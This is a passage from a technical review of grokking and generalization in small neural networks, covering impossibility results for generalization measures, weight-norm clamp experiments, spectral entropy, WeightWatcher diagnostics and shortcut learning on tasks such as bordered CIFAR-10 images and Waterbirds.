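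Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, proved that the difficulty is not just a lack of ingenuity. The core of their argument fits into a small example. Take 1,000 inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and a network flexible enough to fit any labelling. It trains on 500 of them, fits those perfectly, and gives some answer to each of the other 500. There are two possibilities:

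- The remaining true labels happen to match the network's answers, so its error over all 1,000 inputs is zero.
- The remaining true labels are coin flips, so the network gets about 250 wrong, and its error is 25%.

The network and its training set are the same in both cases, so a formula that uses nothing else must give the same estimate for both. The best compromise, 12.5%, is off by 12.5 percentage points in each. A theorem by Gastpar and colleagues generalizes this. If the training set is at most half as large as the largest set of inputs that the network could label in every possible way, no such formula can be accurate to within 12.5 percentage points for all tasks and training methods, and it fails for a large share of their combinations. The theorem covers formulas that use the complete network, so a formula that uses only a summary of the network can do no better.

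Knowing the training method does not fully solve the problem. Gastpar and colleagues study rules that multiply each input digit by a fixed number, add the results and take the remainder modulo 11. Any two different rules of this kind agree on only one input in 11, so a network that learns one of them is either always right or wrong about 91% of the time. They consider training methods that are biased towards some of these rules and therefore succeed on them. When there are too few examples to determine the rule, no formula can estimate the error rate of such a method to within 45 percentage points in more than about 60% of cases. Guessing at random between error rates of 0% and 91% would succeed in half of cases.

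These theorems are about measures that must work for every possible task. They do not show that a given measure fails on a given task or apply to testing the network on held-out examples. Gastpar and colleagues suggest that anyone who proposes a measure should say which tasks or training methods it is for, and they acknowledge that other researchers may not think a measure needs to work everywhere.

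More recent work has mostly added to doubts about measures computed from trained weights. Zhang and Louis found that one of the best-regarded measures gave nearly the same values for three image datasets of very different difficulty. A better predictor was the probability that random weights would produce a function that fits the training set. But that probability does not depend on the trained network, so it cannot reveal a transition during training.

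Zhang and Louis also discuss the objections that normalized measures already correct for scale, and that a good measure should respond to the optimizer, since the optimizer can affect what the network learns. They reply that even the improved versions varied widely in their tests, and that a measure should change when a network's performance changes and stay the same otherwise. This standard is reasonable and would deal with rescaling, but it would not help with relabelling, because a network trained on the faulty answer key performs perfectly by that key.

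### How a reading can still be evidence

A reading can't prove that a network is correct, but it can make correctness more likely. Bayes' rule, which also lies behind the earlier formula for the share of true alarms, takes a simpler form with odds:

odds after the reading = odds before × (chance of the reading if correct ÷ chance of the reading if incorrect)

For Wang and colleagues' alarm, the ratio in brackets is 0.80 ÷ 0.50 = 1.6, which turns even odds of grokking into odds of 1.6 to 1. A ratio of 20 would turn even odds into odds of 20 to 1.

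The odds before the reading have to come from somewhere. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate this with a function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it always returns its input. But the remainder of

x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

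after dividing by 19 also fits all three observations, and it gives 9 for an input of 0. In all, 19¹⁶ functions fit, or about 288 quintillion, and equal numbers of them give each of the 19 possible answers for 0. Someone who began by treating every function as equally likely would have learned nothing about that answer. Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that any useful prediction starts from a preference that the data did not supply. They argue for preferring functions that a short program can compute, given the information already available.

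In modular addition, researchers have good reasons for such a preference. They have studied the task closely enough to name the likely outcomes, a lookup table and the addition rule. Suppose the two are equally likely, and that some reading appears in 90% of networks that learned the rule and 5% of those that only memorized. The reading is then 18 times as common in networks that learned the rule, so observing it raises the probability of the rule from 50% to about 95%.

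Theory can provide this kind of support too. In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) study a small two-layer network learning modular addition. In one version of the task, the network receives three numbers and has to indicate whether the third is the sum of the first two. They prove that if the network fits its training examples perfectly and its largest weight stays below a bound, its error on the other examples will also be small. The share of possible examples it needs for this is roughly inversely proportional to the modulus, apart from slowly growing factors. They also prove that while a network still behaves like a simpler model with fixed features, as it tends to early in training, it can fit the training set but can't generalize unless it has seen a fixed share of all possible examples.

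This result is consistent with the impossibility theorems because Mohamadi and colleagues specify both the task and the type of network. They also assume that the training labels are correct sums. If the labels came from the faulty answer key, small weights would be evidence that the network had learned the faulty rule.

A reading is less informative when one of the rivals would produce it too. Training examples with sums below 97, for instance, fit both wrapping around and stopping at 96. The probabilities in the first two columns are invented for illustration:

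| What the network learned | Probability before the reading | Chance of the reading | Probability after the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition that wraps around (intended) | 40% | 90% | 64% |
| A lookup table | 40% | 5% | 4% |
| Addition that stops at 96 | 20% | 90% | 32% |

The reading nearly eliminates the lookup table, which raises the probability of the intended rule, wrapping around, from 40% to 64%. But wrapping around is still twice as likely as stopping at 96, as it was before the reading. Repeating the measurement would not change that ratio, and neither would adding other measurements that come out the same under both rules. Testing the network on 60 + 60 would change it, because wrapping around gives 23 and stopping gives 96.

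## Small-network experiments in which norms and spectra part from generalization

Much of the evidence on whether measurements of a network's weights correlate with generalization concerns the weight norm, in networks small enough to train hundreds of times. The norm clearly somewhat influences when these networks generalize, but some generalized while their norm was rising. In other experiments, the norm fell and the error dropped sharply, but the model still had the wrong answer.

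### The case for the weight norm

The best-known argument linking weight norm to generalization comes from Omnigrok, a 2022 paper by Liu, Michaud and Tegmark. As Truong and colleagues summarize it, the networks that generalize have moderate weight norms. A network with large weights can fit its training examples without generalizing, and it generalizes once weight decay has reduced the norm.

This would explain the long delay in grokking. After memorization the gradients are small, so weight decay shrinks the weights steadily with little to offset it. With a learning rate of 0.001, the norm takes about 693 steps to halve if the weight decay is 1, and about 6,930 if it is 0.1.

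In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97 with 384 combinations of width, training-set size, learning rate and weight decay. Nearly all the runs with a weight decay of 1 or more generalized, compared with fewer than 60% of those with a weight decay of 0.1. Kataria tracked the norm in 20 runs, 14 of which had a real delay between memorizing and generalizing. In all 14, the norm was lower when the network generalized than when it had just memorized, by a median of 58%.

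The result is very consistent, but every run used weight decay, which lowers the norm of almost any network that has stopped learning. All 14 networks also eventually generalized, so there were no failed runs to compare them with. Kataria suggests that generalization happens when the norm falls to 30% to 50% of its value at memorization, but about a quarter of the networks generalized while the norm was still above 54% of that value. The norm at memorization did not predict when a network would generalize (rank correlation 0.06), although networks whose norm fell faster did generalize sooner.

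### Holding the norm in place

Truong and colleagues tried to settle whether the falling norm causes generalization by controlling the norm directly.

The first experiments used ordinary training on addition modulo 59. The norm was always close to 55 when held-out accuracy reached 90%, whether the network trained on 30% or 65% of the addition table. In runs with stronger weight decay, a tenfold change in the learning rate changed the time needed to generalize by a factor of seven, but changed the norm at generalization by less than 1%. It looked as if the norm had to fall to a particular value before a network could generalize.

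The main experiment, which they call a clamp, went as follows:

1. Train a network normally and record its norm when held-out accuracy reaches 90%. With 40% of the table and a weight decay of 1, this norm was 54.6.
2. Start again with the same initial weights and training examples, and wait until the network has memorized them.
3. From then on, after every training step, multiply all the weights by whatever factor brings the norm to a chosen multiple of 54.6. For a multiple of 1.15, the target is 62.8. If a step leaves the norm at 62.5, the factor is about 1.005.
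4. Continue until held-out accuracy reaches 90%, and record the step.

Under the clamp, training can still change individual weights and shift some of the norm from one layer to another, but the total stays fixed. With 16 random seeds for each target and a learning rate of 0.001, the results were:

| Multiple of the usual norm | Norm held at | Median steps to 90% held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
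| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 |

The networks generalized at whatever norm Truong and colleagues held them at, so no particular norm was necessary. But the delay depended strongly on it. If ρ is the multiple in the first column, then over the first three rows

delay ∝ e^(7.5ρ)

The delay grows roughly as the norm to the power of 7.5, so each extra 10% of norm about doubles it. The exponent was similar for the four usable moduli, which ranged from 41 to 71.

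The paper's headline figure is a 19-fold change in the delay as the norm goes from 0.85 to 1.30, the full range of the table. Over the range of the exponential fit, from 0.85 to 1.15, the change is ninefold. Extending the exponential to 1.30 would give a change of about 29-fold, so the delay grows more slowly than the fit predicts at the top of the range. A finer sweep with ten levels put the change in behaviour between 1.25 and 1.30.

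None of the networks held at a norm of 71.0 generalized before step 20,000. Truong and colleagues had previously stopped training at that point and concluded that a high norm prevents generalization. Most of these networks generalized when given 30,000 steps, and all of them did in a follow-up with 160,000 steps.

Their controls suggest that the repeated rescaling itself was not the cause. Networks held at exactly their usual norm took about as long as networks trained freely. Rescaling the weights once and then training freely had little effect, because training soon brought the norm back. Making the learning rate eight times larger shortened the delay by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2, depending on the norm, much less than 19.

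Parts of the interpretation are less secure. Truong and colleagues accept that holding the norm low has the same effect as using more weight decay. They argue that the slow, high-norm states are different because no weight decay can reach them, but they compared these states only with runs at weight decays of 1 and above. In their ordinary runs with a weight decay of 0.3, the norm at generalization was about 63, roughly the same as in the third row of the table.

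The effect also depends on the network and the task. In a small attention model without normalization layers, the exponent was about 15 instead of 7.5. Adding normalization layers weakened the effect to at most about a factor of two. On sparse parity, holding the norm high gave the same results as using less weight decay.

Truong and colleagues suggest that the norm may determine when a network generalizes, and that the formation of internal circuits may determine what it learns. They present this only as a possibility because they did not intervene on the circuits. Their evidence about the norm concerns only timing, since every network trained on correct sums and they measured the step at which accuracy passed 90%.

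A clamped norm can strongly affect generalization without showing whether the network has generalized. A network held at a norm of 71.0 has only memorized at step 10,000 and has probably generalized at step 28,000, but its norm is the same at both steps. Someone who knew the norm could estimate how long generalization would take, but would have to test the network to find out whether it had happened.

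### Generalization while the norm grows

Without a clamp, the norm can move in the opposite direction from that in Omnigrok. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) trained a network on 40% of the modulo-97 addition table and replaced weight decay with other penalties. One penalised the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes many weights to zero. Another penalised the sum of each weight matrix's singular values, which favours matrices that act in only a few directions.

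Both penalties produced grokking, and weaker penalties produced longer delays. With the absolute-value penalty, the weight norm rose and the network still generalized. This penalty can fall while the norm rises. For example, if training changes four weights of 1 to 3, 0, 0 and 0, the sum of their absolute values falls from 4 to 3, but their norm rises from 2 to 3.

Notsawo and colleagues also prove, more generally, that training with a weak penalty has two phases under certain conditions on the loss. The model first fits the training data while staying close to its starting point. It then drifts towards a low-penalty solution, over a number of steps inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and the penalty strength. This second phase leads to generalization only if the low-penalty solution is also the correct one, which depends on the task.

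In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained a "teacher" network on addition modulo 113 until it generalized. They then trained "student" networks on addition modulo 107 using both the correct answers and the teacher's output probabilities, a method called distillation. The students generalized without weight decay, and their norms rose throughout training. They generalized this way even when trained on 20% of the addition table, which was too little for networks without a teacher to generalize within 30,000 steps.

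Singh and colleagues show that a network can reach a general solution while its norm grows. They conclude that neither weight decay nor a falling norm is essential to grokking, but their results are weaker evidence about ordinary grokking, because the student networks learned from a network that had already generalized and often generalized themselves without the usual long delay.

Truong and colleagues discuss several such findings and limit their claim to fit them. They say that the norm controls the delay in networks where it sets the scale of the outputs, and that its influence weakens or disappears with normalization layers or a penalty on something other than the norm. This reasonably reconciles the experiments, but it also means that a rising or falling norm is hard to interpret without knowing the network's architecture and training setup.

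### A sudden improvement that is not generalization

If the low-penalty solution is the wrong one, the second phase of training can produce a sharp improvement without reaching the right answer. Notsawo and colleagues call this "grokking without understanding", a phrase they take from Levi, Beck and Bar-Sinai's work on linear models.

In one experiment, a simple model had to recover a hidden list of 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 weighted sums of the list's entries. Many different lists fit the same 30 sums, so the model can match its training data perfectly and still have the wrong list. With a small penalty on absolute values, the model fitted the sums first and recovered the hidden list much later, as in grokking.

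Weight decay gave a different result. When the model started with large values, its error on the training sums fell quickly. Its distance from the hidden list fell abruptly much later, as the norm came down, but never reached zero.

The same thing happens with two unknown numbers and one sum. Suppose the hidden list is (1, 0), and the model knows only that twice the first number plus the second is 2. Three of the lists that fit are:

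| List | Norm | Sum of absolute values | Distance from the hidden list |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 8), a possible early fit | 8.54 | 11 | 8.94 |
| (0.8, 0.4), the fit with the smallest norm | 0.89 | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| (1, 0), the hidden list | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Weak weight decay moves the model from the first row almost to the second. The norm falls by about 90% and the error by 95%, while the fit to the training sum stays almost perfect. The model then stops changing, because the correct answer has a larger norm than the one it has reached. A penalty on absolute values favours the third row instead.

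Notsawo and colleagues prove that the final error under weight decay is at least the length of the part of the hidden list that does not affect the training sums. In the two-number example, that length is 0.45, exactly the error that remains. They also observed the abrupt drop when the model had far fewer sums than it needed to recover the list, a case in which more training would not have helped.

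This failure is easy to detect by testing the model. When asked for the first number alone, it would output 0.8 instead of 1. But an observer who saw only the falling norm and the sudden drop in error, without checking the final error, could easily mistake the failure for successful grokking.

The same penalty can succeed in a different model. When Notsawo and colleagues represented each unknown as a product of three or more trainable numbers, large starting values and a little weight decay did lead to ordinary grokking. With the same penalty and data, the model's structure can therefore determine whether the late improvement is real generalization.

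### The same norm at different accuracies

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026), from the group behind the clamp experiment, reports a more direct problem with using the norm as an indicator. The group trained ten small transformers on 20% of the modulo-97 addition table. The norm rose and then levelled off despite a weight decay of 1, and the networks reached 99% held-out accuracy at step 14,360 on average. Low accuracy occurred across the whole range of norms, and some saved copies of the networks had nearly identical norms but very different accuracies.

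The researchers proposed a different observable, which they calculated from activations instead of weights. Every 200 steps, they recorded the 128 activations just before the output layer for 512 training examples. They then worked out how the variation in these activations was distributed over 128 independent directions. If p₁ is the first direction's share of the variation, p₂ the second's, and so on, then

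spectral entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …) ÷ ln 128

The entropy is 1 if the variation is spread evenly over all the directions and 0 if it is all in one. It fell from about 0.78 at the start of training, equivalent to an even spread over 44 directions, to about 0.61 when the networks generalized, equivalent to an even spread over 19.

To compare this measure with the norm, Truong and colleagues took 1,436 readings from before the networks generalized and tried to predict how many steps remained. They used the same type of formula for each measure and reported R², the share of the variation in the remaining time that the formula explains:

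| Measure | R² |
|---|---|
| Distance of the entropy from its average value at generalization, 0.609 | 0.507 |
| Entropy on its own | 0.379 |
| Weight norm | 0.074 |

The first measure has an advantage because the value 0.609 comes from the same ten runs. But entropy alone still explained about five times as much of the variation as the norm did.

Preventing the entropy from falling also delayed generalization. During training, the researchers mixed 10% of another example's activations into each example's own, and the networks took about 5,000 more steps on average to generalize. In a larger set of runs, they also rescaled the weights so that the norm followed its usual course, and the delay was about 8,300 steps. This suggests that the norm did not cause the delay, although they acknowledge that mixing activations could have affected training in other ways.

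Their claim about advance warning is less convincing. They say the entropy crossed 0.609 before generalization in every run, but individual networks had readings as high as 0.654 when they generalized. Since the entropy was falling steadily, at least one network must have generalized before its entropy reached the threshold.

A fall in entropy was also not enough for generalization. In a simpler network without attention, trained on addition modulo 41, entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the threshold. The network memorized its training examples within 500 steps, but its held-out accuracy stayed near zero for all 80,000 steps. A transformer trained on the same task generalized after about 1,600 steps. Truong and colleagues conclude that falling entropy is necessary but not sufficient in their setting, and suggest that attention helps a network find the task's periodic structure.

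Attention can't be the whole explanation, because in the clamp experiment the same group used networks without attention on the same task, modulo 41, and all of them generalized. Some other difference between the two setups must matter. The low entropy showed only that the activations had become concentrated in a few directions, not that those directions were useful for addition.

### Collapse after generalization

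A network that has generalized may later stop generalizing. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a small classifier on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for ten million steps, without weight decay. The network fitted all its training images by about step 100,000, and its accuracy on held-out images peaked around step one million. By step ten million, held-out accuracy had fallen to about 50%, while training accuracy was still perfect. They call this late collapse "anti-grokking".

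*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* also reports a similar collapse in modular addition, where a small transformer's held-out accuracy fell from an average of 97% to 68%. The abstract overstates both collapses by describing them as a return to chance, since guessing would score 10% on the digits and about 1% on the additions.

Most of the measures that Prakash and Martin tried on the digit classifier did not distinguish the collapse from the improvement before it:

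- The weight norm rose throughout, both when the network was learning to generalize and when it was losing the ability.
- The share of nearly inactive units also generally kept rising, apart from a slight dip near the peak.
- The effect of setting 10% of the weights to zero stayed small, although earlier work had linked a small effect to good generalization.
- An entropy computed from the sizes of individual weights fell sharply during the collapse. An earlier study had proposed such a fall as a sign that a network was beginning to generalize.

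Prakash and Martin argue that two other measures do reveal the collapse. Both come from WeightWatcher, an open-source tool that Martin develops, and require no training or test data.

The first measure describes the spectrum of each layer. For a weight matrix W with N rows, the program calculates the eigenvalues of WᵀW ÷ N, which are the squared singular values of W divided by N. It then fits a power law to the largest of them:

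density of eigenvalues at size λ ∝ λ^(−α)

A lower exponent α means very large eigenvalues are more common. If the fitted eigenvalues follow an exact power law, the share that are more than ten times the smallest is 10^(1 − α), which is one in 1,000 when α is 4 and one in ten when α is 2. According to the theory behind the tool, layers with an exponent above 5 or 6 are close to random, an exponent of 2 is ideal, and anything below 2 is a sign of overfitting.

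The second measure counts what the researchers call correlation traps. The program shuffles all the entries of a weight matrix at random, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement but keeps the values. Random matrix theory predicts a range for the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix, and a trap is an eigenvalue far above that range.

Shuffling has removed the patterns, so a trap must come from the values themselves, such as a few very large weights. In a 200-by-200 matrix, a single weight about 28 times the typical size would be enough to produce one.

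In the digit classifier without weight decay, the two measures changed as follows:

| | Around step 100,000 | Around step 1 million | Around step 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | Still low | At its peak | About 50% |
| Average exponent over two layers | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Average number of traps, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Average number of traps, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

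The change in the last column is large, and the weights offer some evidence of what went wrong. Prakash and Martin plotted the first layer's leading singular direction as an image. It looked like noise before the network generalized, a smooth ring at peak accuracy, and a figure 8 after the collapse. They interpret the figure 8 as a sign that the layer had begun to store particular digit shapes from the training set. Weight measurements can therefore justify examining a network more closely, and can sometimes help explain a failure.

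The numbers fit the theory less well at peak accuracy, when the average exponent was 2.9 and the first layer's was 3.6, compared with the ideal value of 2. The timing of the warning is also unclear. In the 2025 paper, the exponent fell below 2 before and during the collapse, but in the 2026 paper it did so just after accuracy had dropped.

Traps also appeared in a run with a weight decay of 0.01, where the digit classifier's accuracy slipped slightly from its peak and then stayed high. By step ten million, this network had two traps in its first layer and one in its second. That was fewer than in the collapsed network, but an alarm that fired at the first trap would have gone off in both runs.

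In modular addition, the exponent instead rose during the collapse, from close to 2 at peak accuracy, reaching about 3.1 in one layer. An exponent near 3 therefore accompanied the best performance on digits but a collapse on addition. Prakash and Martin explain that the transformer's spectra have an unusual shape at every stage, which makes the exponent hard to estimate, and they recommend also looking at the full spectrum.

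They acknowledge that networks with exponents close to 2 can generalize badly and that some very good networks have layers with much higher exponents. They still suggest that having an unusually large number of layers with exponents below 2 may harm the performance of two of OpenAI's open-weight language models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The exponents alone are weak evidence for this, because the exponent moved in opposite directions in two small networks that both collapsed.

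## Networks that generalize by the wrong rule

An ordinary held-out test would have caught every failure in the previous section, but it does not catch a shortcut, because the held-out examples come from the same source as the training examples and contain the same coincidental patterns.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network that learned the wrong rule for telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network correctly classified new pictures that followed this pattern. When the pictures no longer followed it, the network did no better than guessing, because it had learned the positions instead of the shapes. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the first set of new pictures,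 since the moons were smaller than the stars.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly poorly in scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to use how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions. Testing it on more scans from the original hospitals would only have made it look more reliable.

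A network's held-out score can be steady even when the network has not settled on one rule. The language models in *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) could fit their training data by following either sentence structure or word order. Their loss and ordinary held-out accuracy were stable and nearly the same for every random seed. On sentences where the two rules differ, some runs settled on one rule, while others kept swinging between the two.

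### The norm-hierarchy theory

*Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (Khanh and Hoa, 2026) proposes that the weight norm can show when a network abandons a shortcut. The paper comes from the group that ran the clamp experiment and extends the Omnigrok account of grokking to shortcuts. In this theory, weight decay moves a network from a high-norm shortcut to the intended rule, which has a lower norm.

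The theory assumes that both rules fit the training data perfectly, so weight decay slowly shrinks the weights once the network has found the shortcut, just as it does after memorization. The predicted delay before the network reaches the intended rule is

delay ≈ constant × ln(V_shortcut ÷ V_intended) ÷ (learning rate × weight decay)

where each V is the squared weight norm of that solution. Suppose the shortcut's squared norm is three times as large, the learning rate is 0.001 and the weight decay is 0.1. AdamW then multiplies the squared norm by about 0.9998 per step, and the norm takes about 5,500 steps to fall far enough. Halving the weight decay would double the delay, and so would raising the ratio from three to nine.

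The proof counts the steps until the norm has fallen to the level of the intended solution. By assumption, every shortcut that fits the data has a squared norm of at least V_shortcut, so a network with a smaller squared norm can't fit the data perfectly by using a shortcut. But the proof does not show that the network has found the intended rule.

The paper is also inconsistent about which solution has the lower norm. In their formal definition, Khanh and Hoa give the shortcut the higher norm because, they say, it puts large weights on a few cues. But they say it has the lower norm when they explain why networks find the shortcut first, and again when they discuss language models. If the shortcut did have the lower norm, the logarithm and the delay would both be negative, and weight decay would tend to keep the network on the shortcut.

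They say that their experiments confirm that shortcuts have higher norms, with ratios of up to 37. But the ratio of 37 in their detailed results compares face classifiers trained with weight decays of 0.001 and 1, not a shortcut with an intended rule.

The argument for this ordering is stronger in modular arithmetic. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* cites earlier work in which the general solution produces larger output scores than memorization for the same norm. In Khanh and Hoa's main experiment, the network can recognize either a ship or a coloured border, and it is much less clear why recognizing the ship should need smaller weights.

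### Photographs with coloured borders

The experiment uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as ships, frogs and trucks. Each class has its own border colour. Each training photograph gets a border in its class's colour with a fixed probability, and otherwise in a random wrong colour. If that probability is 95%, a network that uses only the border colour classifies 95% of the training photographs correctly.

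Khanh and Hoa use three test sets:

- The coloured set has photographs with the correct border.
- The clean set has photographs without borders.
- The shortcut set has borders around plain grey images.

A network that relied entirely on the border would score close to 100% on the coloured and shortcut sets but about 10% on the clean set, the same as guessing. One that ignored the border would score equally well on the coloured and clean sets.

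With a weight decay of 0.1, a small image classifier gave these results:

| How often the border matches the class | Clean accuracy | Reliance on the border (1 is complete) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 78.2% | 0.4 |
| 80% | 74.8% | 0.7 |
| 95% | 58.5% | 0.7 |
| 100% | 10.2% | 1.0 |

The last network would almost certainly have passed an ordinary held-out test, because it could produce its answers from the border alone. Its score on clean photographs shows that it had learned practically nothing about ships or frogs.

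This row is also the closest match to the theory's assumptions, because it is the only one where both rules fit the training data perfectly. Weight decay did not move the network off the shortcut during its 200 passes through the data. Khanh and Hoa argue that a stronger shortcut widens the gap between the norms and so lengthens the delay. A simpler explanation is that no training photograph has a misleading border when the borders always match, whereas at a 95% match one in 20 does, and the network has to use something else to get it right.

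### Norm decay and clean accuracy

The theory predicts three outcomes. With weak weight decay, the norm keeps growing and the network keeps its shortcut. With moderate weight decay, the norm rises and then falls as the network moves to the intended rule. With very strong weight decay, the network fails to learn properly.

Khanh and Hoa tested this with borders that matched 95% of the time. They repeated the test with ResNet18, a larger standard image classifier, using two kinds of normalization layer, BatchNorm and GroupNorm. The norm changes below are for the squared norm, so a fall of 66% means the norm itself fell by about 42%.

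| Network | Weight decay | Fall in squared norm | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier | 0.001 to 0.01 | Under 1% | 58% to 69% |
| Small classifier | 0.05 to 0.3 | Up to 21.6% | 55% to 58% |
| Small classifier | 0.5 to 1 | 42% to 64% | 26% to 44% |
| ResNet18 with BatchNorm | 0.01 | 4% | 73.9% |
| ResNet18 with BatchNorm | 0.1 | 66% | 78.1% |
| ResNet18 with BatchNorm | 1 | 97% | 74.7% |
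| ResNet18 with GroupNorm | 0.1 | 67% | 50.5% |

In the small classifier, the runs whose norm barely fell did at least as well on clean photographs as the runs that showed the supposed signature of a transition. One of the paper's captions contradicts these results by placing the peak in clean accuracy at moderate weight decay. Khanh and Hoa advise developers to treat a steadily growing norm as a sign that a network has kept its shortcut, but here that advice would have led them away from the best runs.

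The two ResNet18 variants with a weight decay of 0.1 are the clearest case in which the norm does not indicate what a network has learned. Their norms fell by almost the same proportion, but their clean accuracies differed by nearly 28 percentage points. Khanh and Hoa suggest that BatchNorm concentrates the effect of weight decay on the channels that carry the shortcut, while GroupNorm does not. They did not test this by intervening on those channels, and the comparison uses only one random seed.

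They conclude that a falling norm is necessary but not sufficient for the transition. The comparison supports the claim that it is not sufficient, but the claim that it is necessary is doubtful, because the BatchNorm network reached 73.9% with hardly any fall in its norm.

Moderate weight decay may still be a good choice. It gave the best clean accuracy in ResNet18 with BatchNorm and in a version without normalization layers, which scored 60.0%, 69.8% and 49.5% at weight decays of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. But a developer identifies the good setting by measuring accuracy on clean photographs, and then does not need the norm.

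The delay formula did not fit either. If the delay were proportional to 1 ÷ weight decay, the correlation between them would be close to 1, but it was −0.43. It is also somewhat unclear how the norm changed. Khanh and Hoa report that it peaked and then fell in all four repeat runs with a weight decay of 0.1, but elsewhere they say the total norm grew throughout at this setting, while the last layer's norm fell by 45% from its peak.

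### Birds and faces

The theory did worse on more natural images. Waterbirds is a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird. Each combination of bird and background forms a group, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

Worst-group accuracy can reveal a failure that average accuracy does not show. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), classifiers with standard training had an average accuracy of 97.3% on Waterbirds test images, but their worst-group accuracy was poor.

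As Khanh and Hoa had predicted, the final squared norm in their runs fell steadily from 937 to 276 as weight decay rose from 0.0001 to 1. But worst-group accuracy stayed between 7.2% and 9.3%. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored about 50%, so the network was consistently wrong about the hardest group, as it would be if it judged birds by their background.

They also trained classifiers to recognize smiles in celebrity photographs, with blond hair as the possible shortcut. Worst-group accuracy was 89.1% with the weakest weight decay and 87.0% with the strongest, although the final norms again differed greatly.

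Khanh and Hoa explain both results by saying that the theory's timing predictions need "clean norm separation". This requires a quantity that equals 1 for networks using the shortcut and 0 for networks using the intended rule, and that rises and falls with the norm. This is a reasonable limit on the theory, but anyone who could calculate that quantity for a new network would already know which rule it used.

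### Networks that return to a shortcut

Weight decay may also fail to keep a network using the intended rule after it has learned it. Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, trained small transformers on lists of five numbers from 0 to 19. The intended rule is to report whether the sum is odd or even, and the shortcut is to report whether the largest number is odd or even.

In the main setting, the two rules agreed on 90% of the training lists, so the shortcut would score about 90% on an ordinary held-out test. Chou and Hoang therefore tested the networks on 2,048 lists where the rules always disagree, so that the shortcut scores 0% and the intended rule scores 100%.

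With a weight decay of 0.1, 23 of 30 two-layer networks scored 100% at some point. With a weight decay of 0.4, 21 of 30 did, but 15 of those then fell back to nearly the shortcut's score, and only six kept the intended rule. Some networks also fell back with the lower weight decay, so strong decay can't be the only cause. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a general theory that weight decay pulls networks away from shortcuts.

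Making the shortcut more reliable also had the opposite effect from the border experiment. When the two rules agreed on only half the training lists, none of the 30 networks learned the intended rule. Chou and Hoang suggest that when the rules usually agree, the network quickly fits the lists on which the shortcut works, and those lists then produce very little gradient. At 90% agreement, the remaining 10% of lists produced about 17 times as much gradient by the end of training, which may have pushed the network towards the intended rule. They did not intervene to test this explanation. The effect also depends on the size of the network, since all 30 of the smallest networks, which had one layer, still learned the shortcut at 90% agreement.

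### Grokking only part of a rule

Some networks grok a rule that works on ordinary held-out questions but covers only part of the intended task. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on 40,000 invented facts of the same form as "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964". The networks also had to answer questions that combine two facts, such as when Barack's wife was born.

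The researchers trained the network on every individual fact but left 5% of the facts out of the training questions. They could then test it separately on new questions about the other 95% and on questions that combine two of the reserved facts.

The network fitted its training data by about step 14,000, when its accuracy on new ordinary questions was still at most 9.2%. After about 50 times as many steps, it answered those questions almost perfectly, a clear case of grokking. But its accuracy on the reserved facts stayed at zero through two million steps.

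Wang, Yue and colleagues traced the failure to where the network stores its facts. When asked when Barack's wife was born, the network looks up "Michelle" in its lower layers and then "1964" in its upper layers. The upper layers can only use facts stored in those layers, and training doesn't push the network to store a fact there unless some training question uses it as the second step.

Stronger weight decay made this network grok sooner. The researchers attribute this to weight decay favouring an efficient solution, since storing facts in two places takes less capacity than memorizing the answer to every question. By the same logic, weight decay should discourage the network from completing the rule, because extra copies of the reserved facts would use capacity without improving the fit to the training data.

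The same kind of transformer did learn a complete rule when the task was to compare two entities, for example by age. It could look up both ages in the same layers, so the reserved facts were as accessible as the rest. Ordinary held-out accuracy rose late in both tasks, but only the comparison network could apply its rule to reserved facts.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, that a transformer could learn to use a reserved fact in the first step of a question but not in the second. They partly solved this problem by making the upper and lower layers share weights.

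*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar design, in which the network runs its input through the same four layers several times. These networks learned to combine reserved facts, but very late. One fitted its training data after about 100 passes over it, later learned to answer ordinary held-out questions, and could combine reserved facts only after roughly 10,000 passes. An alarm triggered by the first rise in held-out accuracy would have gone off long before the network had learned the whole rule. Sharing weights does not fully solve the problem, since a network of this kind in *DiscoLoop* (2026) still made many mistakes, especially on facts that training had never combined.

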